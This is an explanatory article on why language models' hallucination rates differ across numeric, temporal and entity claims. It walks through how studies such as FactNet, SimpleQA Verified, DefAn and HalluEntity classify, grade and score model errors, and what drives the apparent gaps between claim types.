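# Why language model reliability differs across numeric, temporal and factual claims

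## Kinds of claim and how errors in each are counted

Large language models are programs trained on very large bodies of text that answer questions and write prose by predicting one piece of text after another. Much of what they write is right, but some of it is false or unsupported and reads just as fluently. These plausible but false or unsupported statements are usually called hallucinations. How often they occur depends on the model, the question and the kind of claim. For example, a model that gets a person's town right may still get their birthday wrong. Comparing kinds of claim requires some agreement on what counts as a date, a number or a fact, and on what counts as an error in each.

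Here is an invented sentence, of the sort a model might write about a minor public figure:

> Helga Morrow, born in Trieste on 9 March 1951, ran the city's port authority for eleven years and left it with debts of €42 million.

A claim type is the kind of thing a statement asserts, and this sentence contains three. Morrow's links to Trieste and to the port authority are entity facts, which connect a named person, place, organisation or work to another name or attribute. The birth date and the eleven years are temporal claims, which cover dates, durations, the order of events and what was true at a given time. The €42 million is a quantity, a type that covers counts, measurements, amounts, percentages and ranks.

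The categories overlap. For example, 1951 is both a number and a date, and eleven years is a number with a unit of time. An age is harder to classify because it is a quantity computed from two dates. If Morrow, born on 9 March 1951, took the job in 1990, subtracting the years gives 39, but she was still 38 if she started before her birthday. Abbood, Meng and Collier (2025), in *Time to Revisit Exact Match*, note that a birth year alone leaves two possible ages, one year apart.

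Researchers classify claims differently. Abbood and colleagues treat dates, durations and ages as temporal answers. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) classifies the age gap between a painter and his wife as "Number". *The Troubling Emergence of Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Rawte, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2023) groups dates, ages and sums of money in a class called "numeric nuisance", with separate classes for wrong places and for events mixed up between periods. A wrong birthday is therefore a temporal error in one scheme and a numeric error in another. Two studies can disagree about whether models are worse at numbers or at dates simply because they classified the same mistakes differently.

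### How a model produces an answer

According to the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), software joins a user's question to any standing instructions and earlier conversation, then splits the whole text into tokens. A token is the unit that the model reads and writes, and it can be anything from one character to a whole word. The splits can fall in odd places. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the name DEEPSEEK, which becomes D, EEP, SEE and K. Dates can also be split into pieces that do not match the day, month and year, which is called date fragmentation.

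Each token has an index number, which the software replaces with a long list of values called a vector. The vectors pass through a neural network whose internal settings were fixed during training, and the network produces a probability for every token that could follow. The program picks the most probable token or a somewhat less probable one, depending on a setting called temperature. It adds that token to the text and runs the network again, repeating until it picks a special marker that ends the response.

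Suppose the text so far is "Helga Morrow's date of birth is". The network might give "9" a probability of 0.08 and "12" a probability of 0.07, and spread the rest thinly over the other days of the month. The program still picks a day, say "12", then generates the month and year, each conditioned on the text before it. The user reads "12 March 1951" and can't tell from it how flat the first distribution was. For "Helga Morrow's birthplace is", the network might give "Trieste" a probability of 0.85. Both answers are generated the same way and look equally certain to the user.

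### Recall, calculation and copying

What does vary is where the content of an answer comes from.

In recall, the model reproduces something stored in its parameters during training, such as who wrote *Frankenstein*. A closed-book test gives the model no search or documents, so it has to rely on what it stored in training. In calculation, the model works out the answer from other values. Jurafsky and Martin's example is adding 457 and 3, which the model can do inside the network, in written steps, or by calling a calculator program. In copying, the answer is in a document given to the model, which has to find the right words and repeat them. Retrieval means supplying documents or search results when the question is asked.

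The routes fail in different ways but can produce the same wrong answer. For example, a model might wrongly answer that Morrow was 50 when she took over the port in 1990. Working closed-book, it could have recalled her birth year as 1940 and subtracted correctly, or recalled both dates correctly and got the subtraction wrong. With her biography in the prompt, it could have copied her age when she retired in 2001. A grader who sees only the answer cannot tell which error occurred, although the first calls for better stored knowledge, the second for better arithmetic and the third for better reading.

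The wording of a question also does not determine whether a model recalls the answer or calculates it. If Morrow were famous, a hundred web pages might state that she took office at 39, and a model could recall her age without using the dates. "Temporal claim" and "needs calculation" are therefore separate labels, and often only one of them applies.

### Why raw error rates are hard to compare

If we compare claim types by asking a model a hundred questions of each type and counting the wrong answers, the counts depend on several decisions that have little to do with the model.

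Whether a numeric answer counts as an error depends on the tolerance, which is how far the answer may lie from the reference and still count as correct. In a real case from Haas and colleagues, the true number of volunteers in a programme is 8,282 and a model answers 8,333, which is off by 51, or 0.6%. Their grader accepts anything from 8,199 to 8,365, so the answer passes. The rule it replaced, from *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024), required agreement to the last significant figure of the reference, so the same answer failed. The newer tolerance is roughly zero for counts up to 50, about 1% for numbers up to 10,000, and about 5% beyond that.

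A percentage margin can't be applied to a town, since no answer lies within 1% of Trieste. It also works badly for calendar years, because 1% of 1951 is nearly twenty years and 1970 would be accepted as Morrow's birth year. Abbood and colleagues treat percentage error as undefined for dates. A one-year error is 9% of an eleven-year term but 0.05% of 1951, and the second figure is meaningless because it depends on where the calendar happens to start. The common alternative is exact match, which requires the answer to equal the reference. This can be too strict, since it counts "twelve" and "forty" as equally wrong for Morrow's eleven years in office. A study that accepts quantities within 5% but requires dates to be correct to the day is more likely to find that dates are harder, because it scores them more strictly.

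Required precision causes a similar problem. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024) point out in *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap* that "August 4, 1961" and "1961" are both correct answers to the question of when Barack Obama was born. Places can also be given at different levels of precision, from town to region to country to continent. A model might give Morrow's birth as 11 March 1951 in Udine, a city in the same Italian region as Trieste. Both details are wrong if the day and town must match, but right if only the year and region must match. A comparison that required only the year but the exact town would therefore make the model look better at dates than at places.

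Wei and colleagues had their question writers put "what year" or "what date" in place of a bare "when", and "which city" in place of "where". That makes each question fair to grade. It does not make a day as hard as a city. Ellinger and Groh (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence*, try to put both ladders on one scale by asking how much uncertainty a correct answer removes:

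$$\text{credit} = \frac{\log(\text{uncertainty before} / \text{uncertainty left by the answer})}{\log(\text{uncertainty before} / \text{uncertainty left by the finest answer})}$$

One scoring scheme gives more credit to more precise answers. For dates, it starts from a window of 1,000 years and treats a single day as the finest answer. A correct full date scores 1, the correct year scores log(1,000)/log(365,000), or about 0.54, and the correct decade scores about 0.36. For places, the score depends on how many of the 1,092 cities in the data an answer leaves open. A wrong answer loses a full point at any level of precision, and declining to answer scores zero. The scheme is sensible, but its date scores depend heavily on the starting window. If everyone knows that the person lived in the twentieth century, 100 years is the fairer window, and the score for the correct year drops to about 0.44.

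Lucky guesses raise accuracy more in some categories than in others. Leaving out the year and leap days, a person has 365 possible birthdays, and Kalai and colleagues count 364 wrong ones for each right one. There are only seven continents on the usual count. If a model knows half the answers in each category and guesses evenly among the options for the rest, it should get about 50.1 birthdays and 57.1 continents right over 100 questions of each kind, a seven-point gap with no difference in knowledge. Real guesses are not even, which widens the gap. If most of the people in the question set come from Europe, answering "Europe" every time is right much more often than one time in seven, while birthdays offer no such shortcut. Sums of money have no fixed list of options, so they are even harder to guess correctly unless a generous tolerance allows near misses.

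#### Declined answers and the scores that handle them

A model can also say that it does not know. This is abstention, and it breaks the simple link between "not right" and "wrong". Wei and colleagues sort every response into correct, incorrect or not attempted. Write *c*, *i* and *n* for the three counts. The error rate is wrong answers as a share of all questions:

$$\text{error rate} = \frac{i}{c+i+n}$$

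The accuracy of those attempted leaves the abstentions out:

$$\text{accuracy of those attempted} = \frac{c}{c+i}$$

The F1 score is the harmonic mean of that second figure and the share of all questions answered correctly, *c*/(*c*+*i*+*n*). A harmonic mean sits closer to the lower of its two inputs, so a model cannot score well by answering three easy questions and declining the rest. It simplifies to

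$$F_1 = \frac{2c}{2c+2i+n}$$

Here is an invented model that faces 100 questions about dates and 100 about places, and declines far more often on dates:

| | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Error rate | Accuracy of those attempted | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | 30 | 20 | 50 | 20% | 60% | 40% |
| Places | 60 | 35 | 5 | 35% | 63% | 62% |

The model has a lower error rate on dates but a much worse F1, and its accuracy on the questions it attempts is nearly the same for both kinds of claim. All three figures are correct. The error rate is the right one for estimating how many false statements the model will produce per hundred questions, while accuracy on attempted questions is needed to judge whether to trust a date the model has already supplied.

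The choice of score also affects how often a model declines to answer, if developers tune the model to score well. Kalai and colleagues prove that when a correct answer earns a point and everything else earns nothing, abstaining never has a higher expected score than guessing. Even a birthday guess with a 1-in-365 chance of being right has a positive expected score.

F1 only partly discourages guessing. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that a guess with better than even odds always raises the expected score, but their formula implies that the threshold is usually lower, at half the current F1. For the dates in the table, it is 20%. Kalai and colleagues propose a stated penalty instead. The instructions name a confidence level *t*, and a mistake loses *t*/(1−*t*) points. At *t* = 0.9 a mistake loses nine points, so answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above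 90%.

#### Famous and obscure subjects

The last complication is that question sets can differ in how well known their subjects are. Suppose that a model correctly answers 95% of questions about famous subjects and 20% of questions about obscure ones, whatever the claim type. If four-fifths of the place questions are about famous subjects and four-fifths of the date questions are about obscure ones, the model will score 80% on places and 35% on dates. The whole 45-point gap comes from the choice of subjects. Asking for the birthplace and birth date of the same people removes most of this problem, though one of the two facts may still be better known than the other.

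Question sets designed to be hard add a further distortion, because their makers often choose questions by testing them on models first. Wei and colleagues kept a question only if at least one of four model responses to it was wrong. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) starts with questions that reflect what many users want to know and keeps those that are still hard for models. This filtering makes sense for ranking models, since questions that every model answers correctly cannot separate them, but it can remove the evidence needed to compare claim types. If a model misses 100 of 1,000 place questions and 400 of 1,000 date questions, keeping only the missed questions makes its error rate 100% on both types. The fourfold difference then shows only in the number of questions left of each type, and balancing the set by type removes that too.

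## Question sets that compare claim types side by side

Few closed-book tests ask one model about several types of claim and publish an error rate for each. The clearest example is a side experiment in *FactNet* (2026). Shen, Lai and colleagues linked 1.7 billion statements from Wikidata, the open database behind some of Wikipedia's fact boxes, to passages in 316 language editions of Wikipedia. For the side experiment, they turned 2,000 of these facts into short questions, such as "When was Albert Einstein born?", and put them to two models without search or documents. They converted date formats, units and alternative names to a common form before comparing the answers with Wikidata.

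These are their English results for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024:

| Type of fact | Wrong | Correct | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal (dates, periods) | 34.2% | 63.4% | 2.4% |
| Relations (people, organisations) | 31.7% | 65.8% | 2.5% |
| Quantities (measurements) | 16.5% | 80.9% | 2.6% |
| Places | 12.8% | 84.8% | 2.4% |

GPT-4o was wrong about dates more than twice as often as about places. It was wrong about quantities only slightly more often than about places, and much less often than about the names of people's relatives. This is surprising because language models are supposed to be weak on exact figures.

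Some of the differences between these rates are small enough to be due to chance. The sample had 500 facts of each type across three tiers of languages, so the top tier would have about 167 per type if the facts were spread evenly. At that size, chance alone can move a rate of 34.2% by about 7 points either way, and a rate of 12.8% by about 5. The 2.5-point difference between dates and relations could therefore be due to chance, as could the 3.7-point difference between quantities and places. The gap between the two pairs is at least 15 points, which is too large to be explained by chance.

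The four error rates average 23.8%, but Shen and colleagues give 22.4% for English overall. No whole number of errors out of 166, 167 or 168 gives 16.5%, so the groups were probably not equal in size. They also use the same 22.4% for "English" and for the whole top tier, which elsewhere in the paper contains ten languages. If "English" means only one of those ten, each rate could be based on as few as 17 facts, and even the gap between dates and places could be due to chance. The shared figure suggests that the two labels mean the same thing, but the paper doesn't say whether they do.

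The second model, Qwen-2.5-72B, also dates from 2024. It made more errors than GPT-4o in every language tier, but the published results are split by type only for GPT-4o, so they don't show whether the same order holds for Qwen.

Shen and colleagues also sorted the wrong answers by what had gone wrong:

- In 34%, the model confused the subject with a related entity of similar name.
- In 28%, it gave a different date, such as the date of death for the date of birth.
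- In 24%, it gave a wrong number with the right unit.
- The other 14% included invented values with no obvious origin.

When a model substitutes one date for another, the wrong date is often a real one. A model that gives someone's date of death as their birthday has stored a true date for that person but attached it to the wrong event. If the four types contributed equal numbers of questions, temporal facts would account for about 36% of the English errors, and date substitutions could explain up to three-quarters of those. This is only a rough upper limit, because the breakdown may also cover other languages.

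### SimpleQA: many numbers, no breakdown

SimpleQA, the question set that Wei and colleagues built at OpenAI, is much larger and much better known. It has 4,326 short questions written by paid trainers. A second trainer answered each question without seeing the first answer, and the team kept only the questions on which the two agreed. A third trainer then answered 1,000 of them and matched the reference answer 94.4% of the time. After checking the mismatches by hand, the team concluded that about 3% of the questions were faulty (OpenAI, *Introducing SimpleQA*, 2024).

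Wei and colleagues give three examples of such faults, all involving numbers or dates. One question asked for the distance between two cities without specifying driving or flying. Another asked when Richard Nixon retired from the Naval Reserve, and two reputable websites gave different dates. A third asked what year an exhibition showed John Lennon's Rolls-Royce, but this had happened in two different years. Faulty references may well inflate the error rates for numbers and dates more than those for names, though three examples are weak evidence.

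SimpleQA Verified is the cleaned-up version of 1,000 questions that Haas and colleagues made at Google. The mix of answers changed quite a bit between the two. The research group Epoch AI, which runs the questions of Haas and colleagues on new models, gives the later mix:

| Answer type | SimpleQA | SimpleQA Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 32.8% | 22% |
| Person | 24.1% | 20% |
| Number | 15.3% | 19% |
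| Place | 9.9% | 15% |
| Other | 18.0% | 25% |

Haas and colleagues found that 119 of SimpleQA's original date questions, about one in twelve, asked when a municipality in Colombia was founded. GPT-4o's accuracy on the original date questions would therefore partly reflect its knowledge of Colombian municipalities. They removed near-duplicates of this kind, along with questions that shared a source page and questions whose sources conflicted. They also cut questions from the most common answer types, reasoning that a lopsided mix would unfairly penalize a model with a particular weakness, "such as in date processing", but they did not measure whether any model has that weakness.

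#### What the tolerance was worth

The most useful result in SimpleQA Verified for comparing claim types is in a table of processing steps. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google's best model at the time, had an F1 of 56.5 on the 1,073 questions left near the end of the cleaning. Haas and colleagues then added an acceptable range to the numeric reference answers without changing the questions, and the score rose to 58.4.

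Gemini 2.5 Pro attempts nearly every question, so its F1 is almost the same as its accuracy, and 1.9 points on 1,073 questions is about 20 answers. Only numeric references had changed, and there were 201 of those:

$$\frac{0.019 \times 1073}{201} \approx \frac{20}{201} \approx 0.10$$

So the new ranges added roughly 10 percentage points to the score on the numeric questions. The effect was larger where a range was available. Of the 201 answers, 89 still required an exact match, and the researchers set aside 16 as codes, identifiers or mistakes. Another 84 received a margin of about 1%, and 12 a margin of about 5%. If all 20 newly accepted answers came from the 96 with a margin, about one in five of those changed from wrong to right. This estimate assumes that the same responses were graded twice. If the model answered the questions again, some of the gain could be chance.

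Under the old rule, how strictly a number was graded depended largely on how many digits the question writer had copied down. The rule required agreement to the last significant figure, so anything from about 115,000 to 124,000 counted as correct when the reference was "120k", while an answer that was 46 visitors off counted as wrong when the reference was 2,111,578 visitors to Edinburgh Castle. The instructions to the grading model also contradicted the rule by including an example that counted 1.75 metres as correct for a height of 1.73.

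The new ranges also cover some temporal claims. For a question about how long P. N. Bhagwati served as Chief Justice of India, the reference answer is 1 year and 161 days. A model answered 1 year and 162 days, which the new rule accepts because the answer counts as a number. A question about the date he left office would have had no such margin.

#### Scores without types

On SimpleQA in 2024, GPT-4o answered 38.2% of the questions correctly and 60.8% wrongly. OpenAI's o1-preview answered 42.7% correctly. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 28.9% correctly, but it declined to answer 35% of the questions. On SimpleQA Verified, Haas and colleagues measured 55.3% accuracy for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 50.9% for GPT-5. In a December post, Google DeepMind (2025) reported 72.1% for Gemini 3 Pro and 54.5% for its predecessor.

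Haas and colleagues report that models answer nearly all the questions correctly when they can use search and other tools. The questions are therefore hard only when a model has to answer from memory.

Neither paper gives accuracy by answer type. Wei and colleagues classified their answers by type and tested whether stated confidence tracks accuracy, but they reported accuracy and the confidence results only for all questions combined. The missing figures would be easy to produce, because every question in SimpleQA Verified has an answer-type label and Epoch AI lets visitors read the answers and grades of individual runs.

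A breakdown would still need careful reading. Haas and colleagues reduced each overrepresented type to its hardest questions. Dates were originally the largest group, so they may have been selected more strictly for difficulty than places were. Scores from different months may not be comparable either. In August 2026, Epoch AI began telling models that the exercise was a guessing game with no penalty for mistakes, and retired all its earlier scores. Before that, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to answer 82% of the same questions and Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 2%.

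### DefAn, where numbers came last

An older test, *DefAn* (Rahman, Usman and colleagues, 2024), found the opposite for quantities. It has about 75,000 prompts in eight subject areas, and words each question outside mathematics in 15 different ways. About a tenth of the prompts are private. The six models tested were small or early even for 2024, and included GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro and the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.

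Six of the areas have only one kind of answer each. One of these is mathematics, which tests calculation, and the other five work as a comparison of claim types. Dividing the prompts by 15 gives the number of distinct questions. Each cell shows the public set first and the hidden set second:

| Subject area | Answer | Distinct questions | GPT-3.5 wrong | Gemini 1.0 Pro wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
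| Conference venues | City | 61 / 30 | 31% / 60% | 47% / 51% |
| Nobel Prizes | Name | 653 / 67 | 35% / 52% | 35% / 52% |
| Joining the UN or the OIC | Date or year | 183 / 67 | 57% / 38% | 54% / 31% |
| University rankings | Rank | 1,433 / 67 | 93% / 98% | 97% / 96% |
| Australian census | Count | 527 / 67 | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% |

(The OIC is the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation.)

Rahman and colleagues conclude that models do moderately well on names, places and dates and badly on numbers. The weakness on numbers is clear. All six models got every census question wrong, and each got at least 88% of the questions on university ranks wrong.

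The order among the other three types is much less certain. On the public questions, dates were harder than cities for five of the six models and equally hard for the sixth. On the hidden questions, dates were easier than cities for all six. Both sets used the same models, grading and subject areas but different questions. There were only 30 hidden questions about cities, and asking a question in 15 wordings does not provide 15 independent questions. The date questions also vary in precision, since the UN questions ask for a date and the OIC questions for a year, and the public and hidden sets may contain them in different proportions.

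Mathematics was the other area where the models did very badly, with every model getting 97% to 100% of the problems wrong. These error rates are hard to believe, because the problems range from calculus down to sums like 1 + 1, and GPT-3.5 could do simple addition. The grading pipeline stripped punctuation, extracted the answer with pattern matching and compared it with the reference, so it probably rejected some correct answers. The same problem could affect the other numeric areas.

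### A quiz for people and models

Human scores can show whether numeric questions are also harder for people. Sugiura, Yamada and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs and Humans Find the Same Questions Difficult?*, took 3,968 Japanese questions from a quiz app that records how often its players answer correctly. They sorted the answers by script, and 141 were numerals.

GPT-4o answered 95.0% of all questions correctly and 92.2% of the numeral questions, while the players answered 41.6% and 39.7%. The drops are similar in percentage points, 2.8 for the model and 1.9 for the players. An argument that numbers are especially hard for models therefore has to use the relative increase in errors. GPT-4o's error rate rises by more than half, from 5.0% to 7.8%, while the players' rises only slightly, from 58.4% to 60.3%.

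On the 141 numeral questions, though, GPT-4o's shortfall is about four extra mistakes, which could easily be chance. Sarashina2, a model trained mainly on Japanese text, provides better evidence. It scored 83.7% on numerals and 91.8% overall, so it made about 23 mistakes on the numeral questions, compared with the 12 or so expected from its overall score.

Sugiura and colleagues point out that many of the numeral questions require counting, such as how many of the 50 US states have a coastline. Unless the model has stored the total, it has to go through the states and count. The result therefore partly reflects calculation, and is weaker evidence that models remember figures badly.

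The players were racing to press a buzzer and often answered before the question had finished, so the researchers imitated this by cutting the questions short for GPT-4o. With three-quarters of the text, it did as well on numerals as on everything else (92.2% and 92.0%). With half the text, its score on numerals was 9 points lower than on everything else, and with a quarter, it was 26 points lower. Japanese grammar may explain some of the gap. The words for "how many" tend to come late in the sentence, so the opening of a question may not show that the answer is a number.

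The grading method also affected the apparent numeric weakness. When only an exact string match counted, GPT-4o scored 67.4% on numerals. A second check, in which another GPT-4o prompt accepted variant spellings, raised that to 92.2% but added only 11 points over the whole set. String matching alone would have put the numeric weakness at 16 points instead of 3.

### Why a share of errors is not an error rate

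In *MSQA*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked 21 models, including the newest, 1,064 questions about local culture in 11 languages, five times each. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 67.9% correctly and GPT-5.5 55.1%. Claude Opus 4.7 answered 39.5% correctly, declined to answer almost as many, and gave the fewest wrong answers of any model (21.7%). The researchers sorted 43,536 wrong responses by kind, and only 2,862 (6.6%) were numeric, temporal or statistical errors, which at first glance makes models look reliable on numbers and dates.

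It would be a mistake to conclude that models rarely get numbers and dates wrong. The 6.6% depends on how many questions asked for a number or date in the first place, and Chen and colleagues do not give that count. The relation is

$$\frac{\text{error rate for the type}}{\text{overall error rate}} = \frac{\text{the type's share of errors}}{\text{the type's share of questions}}$$

The published share of errors that fell on questions asking for numbers or dates, 6.6%, doesn't show whether models did worse on those questions, because that depends on how many of the questions were of that kind. If 6.6% were, models did exactly as badly on them as on everything else. If only 3% were, the error rate on them was more than twice the average, and if 20% were, it was a third of the average. Similarly, in *FactNet*, 28% of GPT-4o's wrong answers were date substitutions, but that figure alone doesn't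 show how often GPT-4o gets a date wrong.

The boundaries of the numeric and temporal category are also doubtful. Each wrong response went into only one group, and some date errors were placed under "historical event or chronology confusion", which accounts for 21.1% of the errors. For example, one question in that group asks for the city and the day on which a congress of rural doctors opened in Russia in 1871. A sample question from the numeric and temporal group asks when Brazil was raised to a united kingdom, and the printed reference answer is 1916, although the correct year is 1815. If the dataset contains the same error, a model that answered correctly would have been counted as making a temporal error.

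Search helped much less here than on SimpleQA Verified. When Chen and colleagues gave several models standard web search results, GPT-5.2 gained only 4 to 5 points. Local facts are harder to find online, and models do not always use what the search returns.

### The disagreement over quantities

In two further tests, the model is given a text that contains the information it needs, so memory matters less. In *MLQA* (2019), where the model had to pick the answer out of a passage, dates and times were easier than average in every language, while English questions with "how much", "how many" or "how long" were harder. In *Oolong* (2025), where models had to combine information scattered across a long document, questions with a date as the answer were generally the hardest, and GPT-5's lead over the small GPT-5-nano was more than four times as large on dates as on labels. Dates are easy to copy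 from a passage because their format is recognizable, but they are harder to work out from scattered entries.

Put together, the findings look like this:

| Test | Hardest | Easiest | How a number had to match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues | Dates and relations | Places and quantities | After unit conversion, no stated margin |
| Rahman and colleagues | Census counts, ranks, mathematics | Names, cities or dates, depending on the questions | Exactly, no stated margin |
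| Sugiura and colleagues | Numerals | Depends on the model | Exactly, or as a variant spelling |
| Wei and colleagues | Not published | Not published | To the last significant figure |
| Haas and colleagues | Not published | Not published | Within 0%, 1% or 5% |
| Chen and colleagues | Cannot be worked out | Cannot be worked out | Same meaning, as judged by a model |
| *MLQA* (text supplied) | "How much" and "how many" rank among the harder questions in English | Dates among the easier answers | Overlap with the reference text |
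| *Oolong* (text supplied) | Dates | Varies | Not compared here |

The sharpest conflict is between the first two rows. GPT-4o got 16.5% of quantities wrong in one test, while six models got 88% to 100% of ranks and counts wrong in the other. Model strength doesn't seem to explain the whole gap, although GPT-4o is by far the strongest of these models. A weaker model should do worse on everything, yet GPT-3.5 answered about two-thirds of the public Nobel questions correctly while getting 93% of the ranks wrong.

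Tolerance explains only a small part of this. Acceptable ranges accounted for about 10 points on the numeric questions in SimpleQA Verified, while GPT-3.5's gap between Nobel winners and university ranks was 58 points. Rahman and colleagues also asked Gemini 1.0 Pro in 15 wordings for Kobe University's place in a 2022 ranking, which was 386. It answered 386 three times, 334 four times, and 62, 195 and 467 once each. The other five replies gave a broad band of ranks or stated that the university was unranked. A 5% margin would not have made any of the wrong answers correct. Tolerance is a more likely explanation for the census results, because the reference is an exact count of people and a model that knew Australia's population to the nearest hundred thousand would still fail. Even so, the models almost never gave the same census figure for two wordings of one question, which looks more like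 guessing than rounding. *FactNet* has no stated margin either, yet its quantities were easy for models.

Obscurity is a much stronger candidate. GPT-4o's overall error rate was 5% on the Japanese quiz, 22% on the English facts in *FactNet* and 61% on SimpleQA, which selected questions that GPT-4 models got wrong. That is a range of 56 points across question sets, compared with 21 points between dates and places. The Japanese study found a smaller effect of the same kind. GPT-4o scored 9 points lower when the answer had no Wikipedia entry than when it had its own article, three times the drop for numerals, while the players' scores hardly changed. In *DefAn*, fame and claim type are almost perfectly confounded, because the names belong to Nobel laureates and Oscar winners, and the numbers to universities far down a ranking and to age groups in Australian regions.

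Much of that obscurity comes from the choice of relations. Shen and colleagues do not list the relations in their probe, but a related audit in the same paper uses elevation, area and height as its quantities. If the probe used the same ones, most of its quantities had one fairly stable value per subject, like the height given near the top of any article about a mountain. By contrast, a university gets a new rank every year, and a census count applies to one region, one age group and one year. Such figures probably appear less often in training text and are easier to confuse with similar ones. The audit's temporal relations include births and deaths, but also the start and end dates of things like terms of office, which are less prominent than a mountain's height. *FactNet* quite possibly found quantities easy because its probe asked about prominent, stable ones.

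So relation and obscurity together probably account for most of the conflict. Strict matching probably adds some errors on the census, and unreliable answer extraction may add more. None of the tests can separate these causes properly, because none varies the type of claim while holding the subject fixed. *DefAn* comes closest with its questions about football World Cup finals, which ask for the winner, host city and attendance of the same match, but Rahman and colleagues publish only a single error rate for all of them.

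## Errors found in generated text and in everyday use

In ordinary use, the facts a model states depend on the user's request and on what the model includes in its answer, rather than on a fixed set of questions. A short biography, for example, may give an exact birthday, a decade or no date at all. Studies of such text count errors among the claims that models make in practice, often on subjects that people really ask about. These studies are less controlled, because nobody has balanced the claims by type or matched them for obscurity.

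### ChatGPT's biographies, marked phrase by phrase

*Can Your Uncertainty Scores Detect Hallucinated Entity?* (Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed count. The researchers started with 157 biographies that ChatGPT had written for FActScore, an earlier test of accuracy in long answers. ChatGPT had refused the other 26 of the 183 requests. FActScore splits each biography into short statements and records whether the person's Wikipedia page supports each one. Yeh and colleagues used GPT-4o to match those verdicts to the original wording, then checked and corrected its labels by hand. In "He was born on March 9, 1941, in Ramos Mejia", for example, they labelled the date correct and the town wrong.

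The resulting dataset, HalluEntity, has 18,785 labelled units with an average length of 1.63 words. Only 15% are wrong, but the total includes every "he", "in" and comma, which count as correct by default. The rates for particular kinds of word are more useful:

| Kind of word | Wrong |
|---|---|
| Numbers | 36.2% |
| Common nouns | 33.6% |
| Proper nouns | 30.9% |
| Adjectives | 28.9% |
| Names of people (also proper nouns) | 13.4% |
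| Prepositions and similar words | 11.7% |

Numbers come out worst, but only 2.6 points worse than common nouns. They make up 4.4% of the words, or about 1,350. Chance could produce a gap of that size, especially because the words in one date or one biography tend to be right or wrong together.

These are also error rates per word, not per claim. Standard tagging software treats "March 9, 1941" as one proper noun and two numbers, so a wrong birthday adds two errors to the first row of the table and one to the third. The whole date gets a single label, so if only the day is wrong, the correct year still counts as an error. Many numbers in a biography are presumably parts of dates, so the 36.2% combines temporal claims with quantities and gives very little information about how often ChatGPT got a sum of money or an attendance figure wrong.

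"Wrong" here means anything that the person's Wikipedia page does not support, including statements that FActScore had classed as irrelevant. A true detail therefore counts as an error if the page leaves it out. This probably affects minor career details more than birthdays, which Wikipedia usually gives when they are known.

#### Why people's names look so reliable

Yeh and colleagues suggest that the error rate for people's names is low partly because each request named the person whose biography ChatGPT was to write, so the model only had to repeat that name.

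Its effect depends on how many of the names belong to the subject. If the subject's own name is always right and makes up a share *s* of all the names, the error rate for the other names is

$$\frac{13.4\%}{1-s}$$

If half the names in the biographies were the subject's own, the other names would be wrong 26.8% of the time. If 63% were, the other names would be wrong as often as numbers. The paper prints two short biographies as labelling examples, and two of the four people named in them are the subjects. Two examples are too few to establish the share in the other biographies, but a true error rate of 25% to 30% seems quite plausible for names that ChatGPT had to recall. That would be only modestly lower than the rate for numbers.

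One of those examples also shows how the level of detail in a model's answer affects the error count. ChatGPT wrote that the actress Marianne McAndrew was born on November 21, 1942, in Cleveland, Ohio, and that she began acting in the late 1960s. The birthday and birthplace are marked wrong and "the late 1960s" right. A question set would have required a year or a day, but in free text a model can give just the decade, which may make its recall of dates look better than it is.

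HalluEntity has one advantage over the question sets, because a biography usually gives a date, a place and several names for the same person, which keeps the subject's fame roughly constant. But the published rates pool all 157 biographies, including 54 in which fewer than 10% of the units were wrong and 44 in which more than 20% were. Differences between subjects could easily be as large as the differences between kinds of word.

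#### Errors towards the end of a sentence

A word's position in the sentence made a larger difference to the error rate than most word types did. About 9% of the first six words in a sentence were wrong, compared with 25% of those in the middle and 36% of the last six.

Ordinary English word order probably explains much of this. Sentences tend to open with established information and end with new details. In "He was born on March 9, 1941, in Ramos Mejia", the first four words can hardly be wrong, and almost everything after them is a date or a place.

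A second possibility is that errors carry forward. Once a model has written that a footballer joined a Ukrainian club, it will go on to name the club and give a year. If the first step was wrong, the rest will usually be wrong too. Yeh and colleagues did not test this directly, but one of their error-detection methods carries uncertainty about earlier words over to later ones. It missed fewer errors near the ends of sentences, but it also raised more false alarms there, as would any score that simply rose over the course of a sentence.

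The rates by position and by word type come from separate counts, so they don't show whether numbers are wrong so often because they are numbers or because they tend to appear where a sentence gives specific details. The nearly identical rates of 36.2% and 36% fit either explanation.

#### Looking for the errors with uncertainty scores

If a model assigns low probability to the words it gets wrong, software could use those probabilities to flag errors. Yeh and colleagues tried five ways of doing this. They did not have ChatGPT's own probabilities, so they ran the finished biographies through 17 other models and measured how surprising each word was to them. These are the results with Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta:

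| Score | What raises it | AUROC | Flagged units that were wrong | Wrong units flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | An improbable token | 0.57 | 18% | 74% |
| Entropy | Probability spread over many possible tokens | 0.57 | 17% | 86% |
| Claim-conditioned probability | Probable alternatives that contradict the text | 0.57 | 15% | 100% |
| SAR | An improbable token that matters to the sentence's meaning | 0.67 | 26% | 51% |
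| Focus | An improbable keyword, or doubt about earlier words | 0.78 | 38% | 66% |

AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong unit scores higher than a randomly chosen correct one, so random scoring gives 0.5. The last two columns use the cut-off that gave the best balance between them, which the researchers needed the labels to find.

The first three scores are barely better than guessing. Claim-conditioned probability performed best when it flagged every unit in the dataset, so 15% of the units it flagged were wrong, the same as the overall error rate. Focus was clearly the best of the five, but it would still be tiresome to use. In an average biography, 18 of the 120 units are wrong. Focus would flag about 31 units, of which only 12 would be errors.

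Some of Focus's advantage comes from scoring only keywords, which are wrong more often than words like "is" and "to" whatever the model's confidence. Among keywords alone, it was much worse at telling errors from correct words, and it flagged "American" and the film title "A Bronx Tale", though both were correct. The problem with plain likelihood was that it was highest at the start of sentences, where errors were rarest.

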